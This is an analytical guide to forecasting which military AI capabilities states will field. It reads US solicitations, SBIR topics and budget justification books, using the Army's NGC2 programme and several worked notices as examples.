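# Forecasting which AI capabilities states will field from defence solicitations, SBIR topics and budget books

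## From a stated need to a fielded system

Governments buy most military equipment through written procedures, and many publish part of the paperwork. A defence ministry describes a problem, asks companies what they could offer, invites bids, signs contracts and asks the legislature for money. Each step can produce a public document months or years before any soldier receives anything, so analysts read these documents for early evidence of what an armed force will have next. They have few better sources on artificial intelligence, because new targeting software, unlike a new shipyard, doesn't show up in satellite images.

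How useful the documents are for forecasting depends on what happens between the first notice and the working system. The US process is the natural one to study first because the United States publishes more of it than any other large military power.

### One capability through the US chain

The US Army wants to replace commanders' separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with one shared pool of battlefield data and AI tools to sort and analyse it. Nearly every step of this project, called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), has left a public record.

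The process starts with a statement of need, written by people who represent the users rather than the buyers. For NGC2, Army Futures Command, then the Army's modernisation headquarters, wrote a paper called the "Characteristics of Need" that described in broad terms what the system should be able to do. The public record of it is the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) Capability Characteristics* (2024), a notice first posted on SAM.gov, the federal contracting website, on 30 April 2024 to let companies know what was coming. Anyone can read the notice, but by December 2024 only firms certified to handle controlled technical data could download the attached paper.

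Until recently the Joint Staff also checked many such requirements, in a process called JCIDS that older guides still describe. The Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) ended that process and left each service to settle most of its own needs. (The issuing office belongs to the Pentagon, the US defence department, which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War.)

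Next comes the request for information (RFI), which contracting officers and the project office write to learn what the market can do before they commit to anything. The U.S. Army asked industry five questions in its *Request for Information* (2024), dated 30 September 2024, and at first gave firms four days and five pages to answer. It expected the programme to be "heavily dependent" on software analytics and AI, but the only purpose it named for the AI was feedback on the system's own performance. It also wrote that the request was no "commitment, implied or otherwise" to buy. Buyers often circulate a draft after the RFI, and the Army thanked firms for their comments on one in an April 2025 notice reproduced by SAM Daily (2025).

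The U.S. Army published the solicitation itself, *Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2)* (2025), on 16 May 2025, a little over a year after the first notice. Contracting officers write a solicitation to get offers they can legally accept. The familiar form is the request for proposal (RFP), which invites bids against stated requirements. The Army chose a looser form, a "commercial solutions opening", which stays open for two years and lets it pick from proposals as they arrive. It filed the solicitation on the website as a "special notice", the same label it had given the statement of need, so an analyst cannot tell from the label alone which step the Army has reached.

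Awards usually become public through contract notices or press releases, and the staff who write press releases want to show progress. The U.S. Army announced on 18 July 2025 that Anduril, a defence technology company, would build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division for $99.6 million over 11 months (*Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). The contract was an other transaction agreement, which falls outside the normal procurement rules and which the Pentagon uses heavily for prototypes. Lockheed Martin then won a similar agreement for the 25th Infantry Division through an open competition (*Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2)*).

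Official accounts disagree about where the Anduril award came from. The Army described it as the continuation of an earlier agreement, in parallel with the solicitation. In *Army Modernization* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, places both awards under the solicitation. The difference affects estimates of lead time, the interval between the first public document and the first evidence of fielding. Anduril's team had already taken part in the Army's early experiments, and a battalion had tried NGC2 equipment in March 2025, two months before the solicitation appeared. If the Army's account is right, an analyst who measured lead time from the solicitation would be starting from the wrong event.

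The public sees fewer documents during the prototype stage. Software programmes on the Pentagon's fast route must write an acquisition strategy, a test strategy and several other plans (Lugo and Davis, 2026, *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*). These are written for the programme office and its overseers, and outsiders seldom get them. Outsiders have to rely on press coverage and sometimes an audit. The 4th Infantry Division tested the system in a series of exercises that ended in the California desert in July 2026. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), the division's commander called the prototype "functional but not optimized", while the service declared it ready to spread across the force.

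Money for more than a prototype comes through the budget. Each service's budget staff write public justification books to persuade Congress to fund each line. NGC2 was spread across more than one line, so GAO had to add up exhibits to reach a fiscal 2026 request of about $3.3 billion. The data layer, which is meant to provide AI and machine-learning services, accounted for $140 million, or 4 per cent, while communications links, computing and storage took 89 per cent. A large request for an "AI-enabled" system can therefore include little money for AI.

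The fiscal 2027 figures for NGC2 show how easily a spending trend can be misread. Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, gives a request of $904 million for research, development and scaling. Munoz, in *Pentagon budget 2027*, gives $3.7 billion, which covers every element of NGC2 and a second network programme. Compared with the previous year's $3.3 billion, the first figure looks like a cut of almost three-quarters and the second like a rise of 12 per cent. Neither comparison is sound, because the three totals count different things. Defense Daily's *Army Details Request For Budget Line Consolidation In FY ‘27* reports that the Army has also merged about half of the budget lines in its command-and-control portfolio, which makes the next comparison even harder.

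No standard document records fielding, the last step, so analysts piece it together from unit news, audits and officials' remarks. The Army said in July 2026 that deliveries of NGC2 would begin later that year with the headquarters of I Corps, its Pacific formation. In October it gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to continue work on the shared data software, and the corps commander told reporters that the pace of the roll-out depended on resources he did not control. GAO found a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but no schedule beyond 2027 showing which units would get the system when. Two and a half years after the first notice, a forecaster could be fairly sure that some units would have NGC2 but would still know little about how many.

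Meanwhile, three divisions and part of a fourth had already received C2 Fix, an interim package with some of the same hardware and a simpler shared map of the battlefield. Anyone tracking only documents with "NGC2" in the title would have missed the package.

One small reconnaissance drone has gone from stated need to fielded system. In April 2019, the Army and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys from commercial technology firms, chose companies to build prototypes, according to Shephard Media's *US Army picks Skydio for unit-level ISR*. The Army then hoped to field the winner "within months, not years", according to its own *US Army partners with Defense Innovation Unit to leverage commercial drone companies*. The winner, Skydio (2022), announced the production agreement in February 2022, and deliveries began that September, 41 months after the prototype selection.

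### The budget calendar

A yearly budget cycle covering all systems runs alongside the chain for each one. Pentagon policy officials first write planning guidance. Each service then drafts a five-year funding plan, and the comptroller's staff turn the first year of it into a budget. The budget normally goes to the White House in December and to Congress in February, for a fiscal year that starts on 1 October. This work begins more than two years before the year in which the money is spent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

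Planning for fiscal 2022 began in early 2019, more than two and a half years before that year began (McGarry 2022, *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)*). Budget cycles overlap, so in June 2022 officials were spending the fiscal 2022 budget, preparing the 2024 budget and planning for 2025 while Congress debated the 2023 request. The public sees almost none of this work until the request reaches Congress, about eight months before the fiscal year begins.

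A line in a February budget request gives the public early notice of a decision that insiders made well before. It may also reflect what officials thought AI could do two years earlier. On the 2019 pattern, planning for fiscal 2027 would have begun in early 2024, before the Army had posted its first notice about NGC2. To try to make the calendar more flexible, the Pentagon's 2025 memorandum on requirements created a reserve, starting with the fiscal 2027 cycle, that leaders can assign to urgent joint problems late in the process. Money that moves this way will probably leave a shorter public record.

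After the request come three more steps, which news reports often run together:

- **Authorisation** is the yearly defence policy act, in which Congress approves programmes and sets conditions on them. It supplies no cash.
- **Appropriation** is the separate act that grants the money.
- **Obligation** happens when officials commit the money, usually by signing a contract. Depending on the type of funds, they may have several years to do it.

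Each step can change the amount or the date. Congress did not finish the fiscal 2027 appropriation on time and passed a stopgap that froze spending levels through 11 December 2026 (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). Such measures normally bar the military from starting new programmes. The military spent all of fiscal 2025 under one for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Ceder's article ties the uncertainty over NGC2 to the unpassed authorisation act, but the missing appropriation is at least as much of an obstacle.

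### Asking, buying, fielding and using

Many poor forecasts come from treating four events as one. A state *asks* when it publishes a need, an RFI, a solicitation or a budget request. It *buys* when it signs a contract and obligates money. It has *fielded* a system when operational users have it for real work. It *uses* the system when those users rely on it in operations.

Announcements quote contract ceilings, so it is easy to overstate how much a state is buying. Skydio's drone agreement was worth up to $99.8 million over five years, but its base year was worth $20.2 million. A large contract also does not guarantee a working product. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes a contract worth up to $22 billion for Microsoft to supply soldiers with headsets combining AI and augmented reality. It produced no effective prototype, and the Army later transferred the work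 to Anduril.

Officials sometimes call a system "fielded" when it has gone only to trainers or testers. The U.S. Army announced that it had "successfully fielded" the Skydio drone in September 2022, when the recipient was a school for drone instructors. Combat units got it later, and more than 16 brigades had it by the time the Army published *Army begins production of second tranche of short-range reconnaissance UAS*. Even GAO writes that the Army "fielded" an NGC2 prototype to the 25th Infantry Division to test it. A forecaster who takes the word at face value will count training sets and test articles as fielded capabilities.

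Use is the hardest of the four to observe, but it is sometimes the best documented. Toh and Ayoub report that the US military has used tools from Project Maven, a programme begun in 2017 to find objects in drone and satellite footage, to identify targets in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. This kind of evidence comes from commanders and journalists, and hardly ever from procurement notices. A unit can also have a system for years without using it.

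### Why a request might predict anything

A leading indicator changes before the thing it is used to predict, as building permits rise before new houses appear. A lagging indicator, such as a count of completed houses, changes afterwards. Whether a document is a leading indicator depends on what is being predicted. A production contract is a leading indicator of fielding but a lagging indicator of the decision to buy.

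Coming first is not enough, though. A request carries information only if systems that armies go on to field are more likely to have had one than systems they never field. In odds form:

odds of fielding after the request = odds before × P(request | fielded) ÷ P(request | not fielded)

In an invented example, a forecaster gives a capability a 20 per cent chance of being fielded, or odds of 1 to 4. If 80 per cent of fielded systems had a request for information (RFI), but so did 60 per cent of those never fielded, an RFI multiplies the odds by 4/3 and raises the chance only to 25 per cent. If 80 per cent of fielded systems had a production budget line, but only 20 per cent of the others did, a budget line multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the chance from 20 to 50 per cent. Although both documents came early, the budget line is much stronger evidence.

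The argument for expecting a ratio above one is that stating a need takes effort and money. Officials spend months drafting a solicitation, and a budget line takes money that others in the same service wanted. Vendors also have to understand the text well enough to bid, which limits how vague or misleading it can be. For NGC2, the Army held an industry day, released a draft for comment and ran repeated field experiments, and that effort was itself evidence of intent.

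However, the early steps require little commitment. An RFI binds nobody, and a project office can post one out of curiosity or to justify a decision it has already made. The Pentagon's 2025 memorandum directed the services to give industry "a demand signal that supports industry innovation", so some notices are partly attempts to get companies to invest. Such notices may reflect what officials would like to exist more than what they expect to buy. It seems reasonable to give a document more weight the more an office had to give up to publish it, and to treat an RFI with no money behind it as weak evidence.

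### What other governments publish

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), post tender and award notices on procurement websites. These notices can be specific about equipment, but sensitive requirements go only to cleared suppliers, and foreign readers have at times lost access to the sites. The government announces a yearly defence total but publishes nothing like the American justification books. An analyst of China therefore has requests and some awards, but no budget lines to check them against.

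Russia publishes less about its defence procurement. Its multi-year armament programme is secret, much of its defence spending is in classified parts of the budget, and the defence ministry has moved much of its buying off the open state procurement portal. Outsiders often learn more from officials' speeches, trade shows and equipment recovered in Ukraine than from tenders.

Britain posts defence tenders and contract awards on public websites and runs open competitions for early research. For about a decade from 2012, the Ministry of Defence also published a rolling ten-year plan for equipment spending. The spending estimates that go to Parliament are much less detailed than the American budget books, so analysts can seldom follow one AI project through them from year to year.

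The European Commission publishes detailed yearly calls for research and development under the European Defence Fund. These calls resemble American research topics more than orders for equipment. Member states do nearly all the buying of weapons, so a Commission call on autonomous vehicles, for example, is only weak evidence that any particular army will field them. Member states' larger tenders appear in a common EU database, unless a government withholds one on national security grounds.

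## How to read a solicitation and an SBIR topic

An analyst reading a single notice has to decide how much it should change a forecast of fielding. The type of document gives a rough starting point, since some types require much more of an office than others. The notice's details matter at least as much as its type.

### Document types, from least to most commitment

| Document | What the buyer commits | What a forecaster can infer |
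|---|---|---|
| Request for information (RFI) | Nothing | An office wants to know what companies sell |
| Broad agency announcement (BAA) | Some research money for a broad subject | Researchers are interested, and fielding is distant |
| SBIR topic | A small award from money reserved for small firms | An official has described a particular problem |
| Prize challenge | Prize money and a test event, sometimes with purchases to follow | Officials want to see something work |
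| Commercial solutions opening (CSO) | Staff to judge pitches, and usually prototype money | The buyer thinks companies already have most of the answer |
| Request for proposal (RFP) | Fixed requirements and normally a funded programme | The buyer has settled what it wants |

No regulation ranks these documents, and a particular notice can deserve more or less weight than its type suggests.

A broad agency announcement (BAA) invites research proposals on a subject instead of bids for a product. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used one in 2026 to seek theory and algorithms for groups of AI agents that work together without central control. It excluded research that would mainly produce "evolutionary improvements to the existing state of practice". That exclusion suggests officials want something nobody can build yet, so a fielded version is probably many years away, if it comes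 at all. Army Futures Command has a standing announcement for its AI centre that runs from fiscal 2024 to 2029 and covers everything from basic to advanced research. The Army would keep it open whether or not it planned to field any given capability, so it is almost useless for forecasting.

Topics from the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme rank low because an official who writes one has not had to take money from another project to pay for it. Agencies with large outside research budgets must set aside 3.2 per cent of those budgets for the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026).

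Prize challenges vary most in how much weight they deserve. In August 2026 the Pentagon was running a competition for autonomous boats that launch drones, with $100 million on offer and a possible $200 million of purchases afterwards, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon offers $300 million opportunity for drone-launching boats*. That competition deserves about as much weight as an RFP. Only winners of the Army's 2024 xTechScalable AI 2 prize could submit proposals under the matching SBIR topic, according to the U.S. Army's *DoD 24.4 Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Annual Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2024), so counting the prize and the topic separately would count the same need twice.

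A commercial solutions opening often consists of an umbrella announcement, which can stay open for years and describe no particular need, and calls under it, which set out a problem and a timetable. The call is therefore the better evidence for a forecast, and lead time should be calculated using its date.

An RFP shows the most commitment, but armed forces can field systems without publishing one, for example by ordering from an existing contract or through an other transaction agreement. A missing RFP is therefore poor evidence that a project has ended.

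Solicitation labels also overlap. According to its umbrella notice, the Department of War issued its 2026 SBIR topics partly under a broad agency announcement (BAA) and partly under a commercial solutions opening. A search for "broad agency announcement" will return five-year research programmes alongside narrow topics that close in a month.

### What each field is worth

**Issuing office.** A notice is stronger evidence that a capability will be fielded when the issuing office is close to users and has its own budget line. A programme office that already runs a ship's combat system has both, while a research laboratory usually has neither. The contracting office at the top of the notice can mislead because it buys for many organisations, but the description usually names the one with the need.

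**Funding code.** Notices rarely state which appropriation will fund the work. The nearest substitute is the product and service code, which the contracting officer picks from a government-wide list. The Defense Intelligence Agency filed a 2025 call for AI tools under AC33, which covers experimental development in defence research. The Army filed a 2026 RFI on AI agents under 7A21, which covers business software bought with a perpetual licence. The listing for the U.S. Army's *Request For Information (RFI): Intelligence Horizon Scanning Capability* (2026), an earlier survey filed under the same code, shows what 7A21 covers. The Army's code looks closer to a purchase, but the Defense Intelligence Agency was much closer to signing a contract. The code indicates what kind of thing a buyer has in mind, but it is a poor guide to how serious the buyer is.

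Analysts should also check codes against the official list. Federal Compass, a commercial database, republishes the Defense Intelligence Agency's notice for a language-model project but labels its code, AC33, "Defense Ships (Advanced)", probably from an outdated list. An analyst sorting notices by that label would put the project under shipbuilding.

A ceiling value is a poor guide to actual spending, but it can show what an award is too small to fund. The U.S. Army offered up to $300,000 for the first phase of a 2026 topic on drones that defend themselves against swarms, enough to pay a small team for a few months but not to pay for fielding. If the notice gives no value, a figure on a commercial website may be that site's own guess. HigherGov put an "AI estimate" of $1 million to $15 million beside the Army's RFI on AI agents, for which the Army had given no value.

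A short period of performance suggests that the buyer thinks the technology nearly exists. The CDAO, the Pentagon's chief AI office, wants its Swarm Forge project to produce "validated swarm packages" of drones, software and tactics that are ready to move to operational units in 90 days or less. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the office will test them at quarterly events in the field. The 90 days are a target, but the quarterly tests will soon produce evidence of whether the programme works, which makes it easier to forecast than a five-year research effort.

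**Technology readiness.** The US government grades technology readiness from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operation. A notice that requires level 8 is for a nearly finished product, while one that accepts level 3 is open to laboratory results. Many notices give no level, but a test date can indicate how mature the technology must be. *Pentagon puts out call for robot boats that launch attack drones* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted the boats ready to test within 120 days, so only firms with a boat already on the water, or close to it, had much chance.

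**Classification.** Some notices have attachments that only cleared firms can read, or require bidders to hold clearances and secure buildings. An office has little reason to set these requirements unless it expects to use real data, so they are modest evidence that the capability will be fielded. They also mean there will be less public information about later steps. Export-control warnings are much weaker evidence, because they also appear on many military research topics that never lead to fielding. DARPA's *Semantically-Aware ISR*, a 2026 topic on sending less data from surveillance drones, opens with one.

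A named unit or command in a notice is much stronger evidence of fielding than a general mention of "the warfighter", because somebody there has probably agreed to try the product. General mentions can be ignored, since any official can add them to any notice. AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation office, for example, defines a *Specific Topic* (2026) as one with clearly defined requirements and a known Air Force customer, with whom the winning firm will work.

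The **named follow-on programme** is the most valuable field when it is filled in properly. The U.S. Navy's *Human Automation Teaming for Efficient Knowledge Extraction and Test Generation* is a one-page summary of a small-business project by Barron Associates. It names the sponsor, the Navy office for integrated warfare systems, and three undersea-warfare systems that the work could join, including the SQQ-89 submarine-hunting system on surface ships. Each already has users, so the new software would only need to be accepted into an existing system. "Possible follow-on production" with no programme named is much less useful, because agencies routinely add the phrase to keep their options open.

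### How an SBIR project moves, and how to read a topic

The Pentagon spends about $3.1 billion a year on its small-business research programmes, according to Autonomy Global's *Show Me The Quan!*. A topic briefly describes one problem, and firms with fewer than 500 employees compete in three phases to solve it.

Phase I pays for a feasibility study. Phase II pays for further development and a demonstration, usually of a prototype. Phase III is commercial sale or government purchase, and the money must come from outside the SBIR programme. Many projects never reach Phase III. The move into it is the important step for a forecaster, because it means somebody with a different budget has decided that the product is worth paying for.

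Congress tried to narrow that gap in 2026 with "strategic breakthrough awards" of up to $30 million for firms that have already won a Phase II award. The firm must match the money dollar for dollar from other sources. For Pentagon awards, a senior acquisition official must also have committed to put the capability into a service's five-year funding plan, and at least a fifth of the match must be new Pentagon money from outside Phases I and II (Wiley Rein, in *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider* (2026)). A breakthrough award will be one of the strongest signals in the SBIR record because it combines a working prototype, outside money and a place in the budget.

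It is less clear how many awards there will be. The Congressional Research Service describes the cap as 0.5 per cent of an agency's SBIR funds, while Wiley Rein, a law firm, describes it as 0.5 per cent of the agency's whole outside research budget. Under the first reading, the Pentagon could spend about $15 million a year, half the cost of one full-size award. Under the second, which looks much more likely, it could spend more than $400 million.

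Topics follow a standard layout: an objective, a description, a paragraph on each phase, and a final passage on military and civilian uses.

The objective, usually one sentence, can show what the firm would deliver more clearly than the title does. DARPA's *Active announcement topics* includes "Influence Benchmarks for AI Systems", whose objective is a test bed for measuring bias in AI agents and whether they cooperate or deceive in a simulated market. The title alone might suggest a propaganda tool. If the project succeeds, the Pentagon will have a better way to evaluate AI, not a new weapon.

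The description explains why the problem matters, and it is often better evidence about the present than about the future. In a topic from the first release of 2026, the U.S. Navy wrote that the effectiveness of AI for teams of crewed and uncrewed systems against strong opponents "remains a significant challenge". This is good evidence that the Navy did not have a satisfactory system in early 2026, but weak evidence that it will have one by 2030.

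The phase paragraphs show how far the work could get on SBIR money. In the Army's counter-swarm topic, Phase I is a study of algorithms and sensors, and Phase II ends with a prototype on real hardware and in simulation. *Replanning for Evasive Autonomy to Counter Threats* (2026), from the US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), is more demanding. SOCOM wants software that can coordinate at least 200 drones despite jamming and bad weather, and it wants the technology ready for a demonstration more than 100 nautical miles out to sea. A forecaster can later check whether anyone flew 200 drones, but a phrase such as "enhanced autonomy" is harder to check.

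The command's topic is also "Direct to Phase II", meaning it is for work that has already passed the feasibility stage. In a 2026 topic of the same kind, on detecting an insect pest, DARPA told firms it expected them to have already developed a prototype and asked for a technical report to show it. The special operations and Army topics came out in the same July 2026 release. The Defense Logistics Agency's calendar lists 15 February 2027 as the planned award date for that release. The Army's winner could then spend up to six months on Phase I. If Phase II takes two years, which is common, the Army cannot expect a finished prototype much before late 2029, even with no gap between the phases. The special operations project skips Phase I, so it could have a prototype at least half a year sooner. Fielding would come later in both cases.

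Firms and officials list possible customers in the dual-use passage because the programme is meant to produce things that sell. The U.S. Navy told bidders in 2023 that its topics have dual-use potential but "primarily address" the service's own needs. A list of civilian markets, such as farming or disaster relief, is weak evidence that a military will field the technology. A military programme named in the same passage can be the best clue in the whole topic. Real civilian demand can still keep a small firm in business while it waits for a military buyer.

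### Why open topics say so little

In an open topic, the agency invites firms to propose whatever they think might be useful. Such topics may be a good way to find suppliers, and economists who compared them with conventional ones have found benefits for the winning firms. But they provide almost no evidence of what the state wants, because the Air Force would publish the same open topic whether it was about to field AI co-pilots or had no interest in them. The request is equally likely in both cases, so the ratio in the odds formula is one and the forecast should not change. The awards are the first useful evidence, and the evidence is stronger if a military unit agrees to try a winner's product.

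An analyst has to read a topic's objective to tell whether it is open, because series numbers and labels can mislead. The U.S. Navy (2026) put its open topics in the series numbered 26BX and its conventional ones in 26BZ, but 26BX also includes the Army's narrow counter-swarm topic, and 26BZ includes a DARPA topic labelled "open". The DARPA topic is only partly open, because firms could propose any medical product but it had to work on both soldiers and military dogs.

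### The gap of 2025–26

The legal authority for SBIR and its sister programme for joint work with universities expired at the end of September 2025. President Trump signed a renewal on 13 April 2026, which runs to the end of September 2031.

According to the Defense Logistics Agency's calendar, the Pentagon previewed one batch of topics on 3 September 2025, but firms could not submit proposals until 13 April 2026, 222 days later. The wait is normally about three weeks. Awards were planned for 9 November 2026, 14 months after the preview.

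New topics followed the reauthorization immediately. The Department of War's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization* (2026), a press release dated 13 April, announces 91 topics in the new programme's first release. It gives their preview date as 13 March, which must be an error because the reauthorization law did not yet exist. The Defense Logistics Agency's calendar gives 13 April, and the first DARPA topics closed on 3 June, as scheduled in that calendar. Autonomy Global reports that 90 topics were open and another 43 were in preview by the time of a briefing in May.

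A chart of topics per quarter would therefore show a fall to zero in late 2025 and a surge in spring 2026, but neither would reflect a change in what the armed forces wanted. During the lapse, officials still had problems to solve but lacked the authority to fund small firms to solve them, and some of the spring surge was the resulting backlog.

Leaving out the missing months does not make the series consistent, because the programme changed after the lapse. Before the lapse, the Pentagon ran three joint rounds for 2025, according to the Department of War's *Funding Overview*, alongside a separate annual announcement with its own numbered releases. Since the lapse, it has published topics every month. It also promised to sort its small-business research under six new technology areas, including "Applied Artificial Intelligence". But DARPA's topic on surveillance drones, from the August 2026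 release, still carried the older label "Trusted AI and Autonomy", so the new categories did not fully replace the old ones at the renewal.

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" and "AI" with "SI" (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). DARPA added a note to its list of topics saying it was still updating its materials, and some agencies were still using the old term in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A keyword search for "artificial intelligence" will therefore undercount relevant solicitations and topics from October 2026 onwards, by an amount that differs between agencies.

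Comparisons are safest when they stay on one side of the gap. If a comparison has to cross it, the share of topics that concern AI is a better measure than the number of such topics, and an analyst should read each topic to decide whether it concerns AI.

### A strong notice: the Defense Intelligence Agency's AI call

The Defense Intelligence Agency published *NeedipeDIA Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO), Call # CSO-0025-001* in April 2025. It is a call under an older umbrella opening, so it has a specific purpose and set dates.

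The notice type is "Combined Synopsis/Solicitation", which means the agency was inviting offers and not just opinions. Firms had to send a two-page white paper by 30 April. The agency would then choose some of them to submit full proposals by 23 May, and it planned an award on 16 June. A buyer that schedules every step to a contract within ten weeks has probably found people to evaluate the submissions.

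The buyer is also the user. The agency had set up Task Force SABRE to give its own staff "foundational, enterprise-wide" AI and speed up adoption, so it didn't have to persuade another command to take the result. The notice describes the task force as a "limited duration organization", so there is pressure to deliver quickly, but the project could lose its sponsor before everyone has the tool.

The attachment is more specific than the notice. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* (2025), the agency wanted an interface to several large language models, a way to gather data from scattered sources, and software to draft and assess documents. The interface had to support more than 2,000 people at once. An experiment would hardly need that capacity, which suggests that the agency meant to give the tool to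 a large part of its workforce.

The wording of a solicitation can separate required features from possible later additions. The interface *must* let users switch between models and upload documents, but it need only be "easily extendable" to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. The notice is therefore strong evidence that the agency would field a language-model tool and much weaker evidence that it would field agents, even though the introduction mentions "Agentic AI" prominently.

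Bidders had to be able to handle material up to Top Secret//SCI, a level for especially sensitive intelligence, and needed access to a suitable facility when they submitted a proposal. These requirements rule out many small firms, and the agency would have had little reason to impose them for a demonstration on public data.

Three other lines deserve less weight. The agency "is not obligated to make any awards", but nearly every solicitation includes a similar sentence. The agency also says the call could lead to a follow-on production contract, but names no programme or amount. The code, AC33, points to development work, so the first contract would probably buy a prototype.

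The amendments made the original schedule useless. By 12 May the Defense Intelligence Agency had received more submissions than it expected, extended the evaluation and replaced every later date with "TBD". A later version of the notice promised decisions on the white papers by 30 June, two weeks after the original award date, but still gave no date for an award. The large number of bidders was a good sign for the project, since it meant that many firms thought they could do the work.

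A forecaster reading all this in July 2025 could reasonably have been confident that the agency would get such a tool, but quite unsure when. The notice should have moved the forecast less than its strength suggests, because language-model assistants were spreading through the US government anyway and the probability was already high.

### A weak notice: the Army's RFI on AI agents

On 4 June 2026 the U.S. Army posted *Request for Information (RFI): Agentic AI Platforms for Army Intelligence*. It sounds more advanced than the intelligence agency's call. Analysts would build and run AI agents that reason, look up information and take actions on classified networks.

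The notice is a "Sources Sought", another name for a market survey, and the Army wrote that it was not "a promise to issue an RFP in the future". The notice gave no budget, contract period or award date.

A University of Arizona research corporation ran the survey as an intermediary, together with the Army's headquarters intelligence staff and the Army Research Laboratory. The intelligence staff is a plausible user of the tool, and the notice would be even weaker evidence without its involvement. But the same intermediary had run a survey on another intelligence tool in February. When one organisation can produce such requests every few months, each one takes little effort from the Army.

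Some of the questions are stronger signs that the Army may field AI agents. It wanted a platform for its top-secret network first, then its secret network, then a system for sensitive unclassified data. It asked whether each product already had permission to run there, how long it would take to get from a contract to first operational use, and what it would cost for a 50-person pilot and for 5,000 users. Asking for both prices suggests that officials were more than curious and had at least considered following a pilot with a wide roll-out.

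The Army also asked which existing contracts it could use to buy each product. If it likes an answer, it might order under one of those contracts without publishing a solicitation. An analyst who waits for one could miss the purchase, so it makes sense to watch for an award to one of the likely vendors or a mention of a pilot by an intelligence unit.

The request ends with a "stretch goal" of a platform that can build an agent from a user's plain-language description without further help. The Army said firms did not need this for a viable response, so a headline about self-building AI agents in Army intelligence would be misleading as a forecast, even though it would describe the document accurately.

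The RFI justifies a slightly higher probability that Army intelligence will field agents on classified networks, mostly because of its questions about pricing and accreditation.

### When only a summary is available

In late 2026 OODA Loop's procurement tracker listed a Pentagon call for a "self-replicating evolutionary agentic SI swarming force". The phrase is far more alarming than anything in the two notices above, but the listing adds only that the Pentagon will evaluate platforms that can operate "across all domains" and that the call was due to close in 40 days. It gives no issuing office, value, user or test date, and "self-replicating" could mean software that copies itself or drones that build drones, or it could be a loose metaphor. A forecaster who has only this listing should leave the estimate unchanged and look for the original notice.

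## How to read a budget justification book

A solicitation shows that some office wants a capability, and the budget justification books show whether the department's leaders were willing to ask Congress to fund it. Because the books fill many volumes, most analysts find one line in a summary list, use its number to look up the detailed pages, and compare those pages with earlier years' versions.

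### Finding the line

The Pentagon publishes a summary list for each type of funding. The R-1 covers research and development, the P-1 covers procurement, and the O-1 covers operations and maintenance, which includes fuel, training and many software services. Each row of the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) shows one effort's spending in fiscal 2025, its funding for 2026 and the request for 2027, in thousands of dollars.

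The R-1 splits 2026 and 2027 into two columns each, and the split can matter more than the total. The "Discretionary" column holds money from the yearly appropriation act. The other holds money from reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass a budget bill through the Senate without the other party's votes. A 2027 request in the reconciliation column depends on a separate law that Congress may never pass.

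Searching the lists for "artificial intelligence" gives poor results. Three Army research lines with those words in their titles had a total of $68.2 million in fiscal 2026, and the Army requested nothing for them in 2027. The Army seems unlikely to have given up AI research, and it may have moved the work into lines with other names. But it also requested much less for applied research overall ($914 million, down from $1.5 billion in 2026), so some of the drop could be a real cut, which the R-1 alone can't confirm or rule out.

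The largest AI request of the year, $46 billion for government-owned AI computing, is in the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) but not in the R-1. About $12.3 billion is operations money, and most of the rest, $29.5 billion, is in a procurement line called "Major Equipment, OSD" (Office of the Secretary of Defense). An analyst who starts from the overview volumes and traces each headline figure to its budget lines will catch requests like this one, which a keyword search would miss.

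### Decoding the number

Each research line has a program element number, which usually stays the same from year to year while the line's position in the list changes. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's office for drones that work together, is program element 0604539D8Z:

- **06** is the broad programme, here research and development. Other codes include 03 for intelligence and communications and 12 for space.
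- **04** is the stage of research, here prototypes.
- **539** identifies the particular effort.
- **D8Z** is the owner, here the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The Army's numbers end in A, the Navy's in N, the Air Force's in F and DARPA's in E.

Looking only at program element numbers that begin with 06 would have missed Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI project, which was listed under 0307588D8Z. The digits that indicate development stage are also unreliable. The Air Force's number for F-35 upgrades, 0604840F, suggests a prototype, although the aircraft has been in service for years. The R-1 lists the budget activity in a separate column, which is more reliable.

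| Budget activity | Fiscal 2027 request | What a forecaster can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | $2.1 billion | Any fielded system is far off |
| 2. Applied research | $6.1 billion | Researchers have a military problem in mind but no product |
| 3. Advanced technology development | $17.4 billion | A demonstration is likely, though perhaps with no user waiting |
| 4. Advanced component development and prototypes | $103.8 billion | Officials want to try a prototype in realistic conditions |
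| 5. System development and demonstration | $48.3 billion | Engineers are preparing a particular system for production |
| 6. Management support | $13.6 billion | Very little, since this mostly pays for test ranges and overheads |
| 7. Operational system development | $132.8 billion | The money improves something already in service |
| 8. Software and digital technology pilots | $2.0 billion | One fund pays to develop, buy and run the software |

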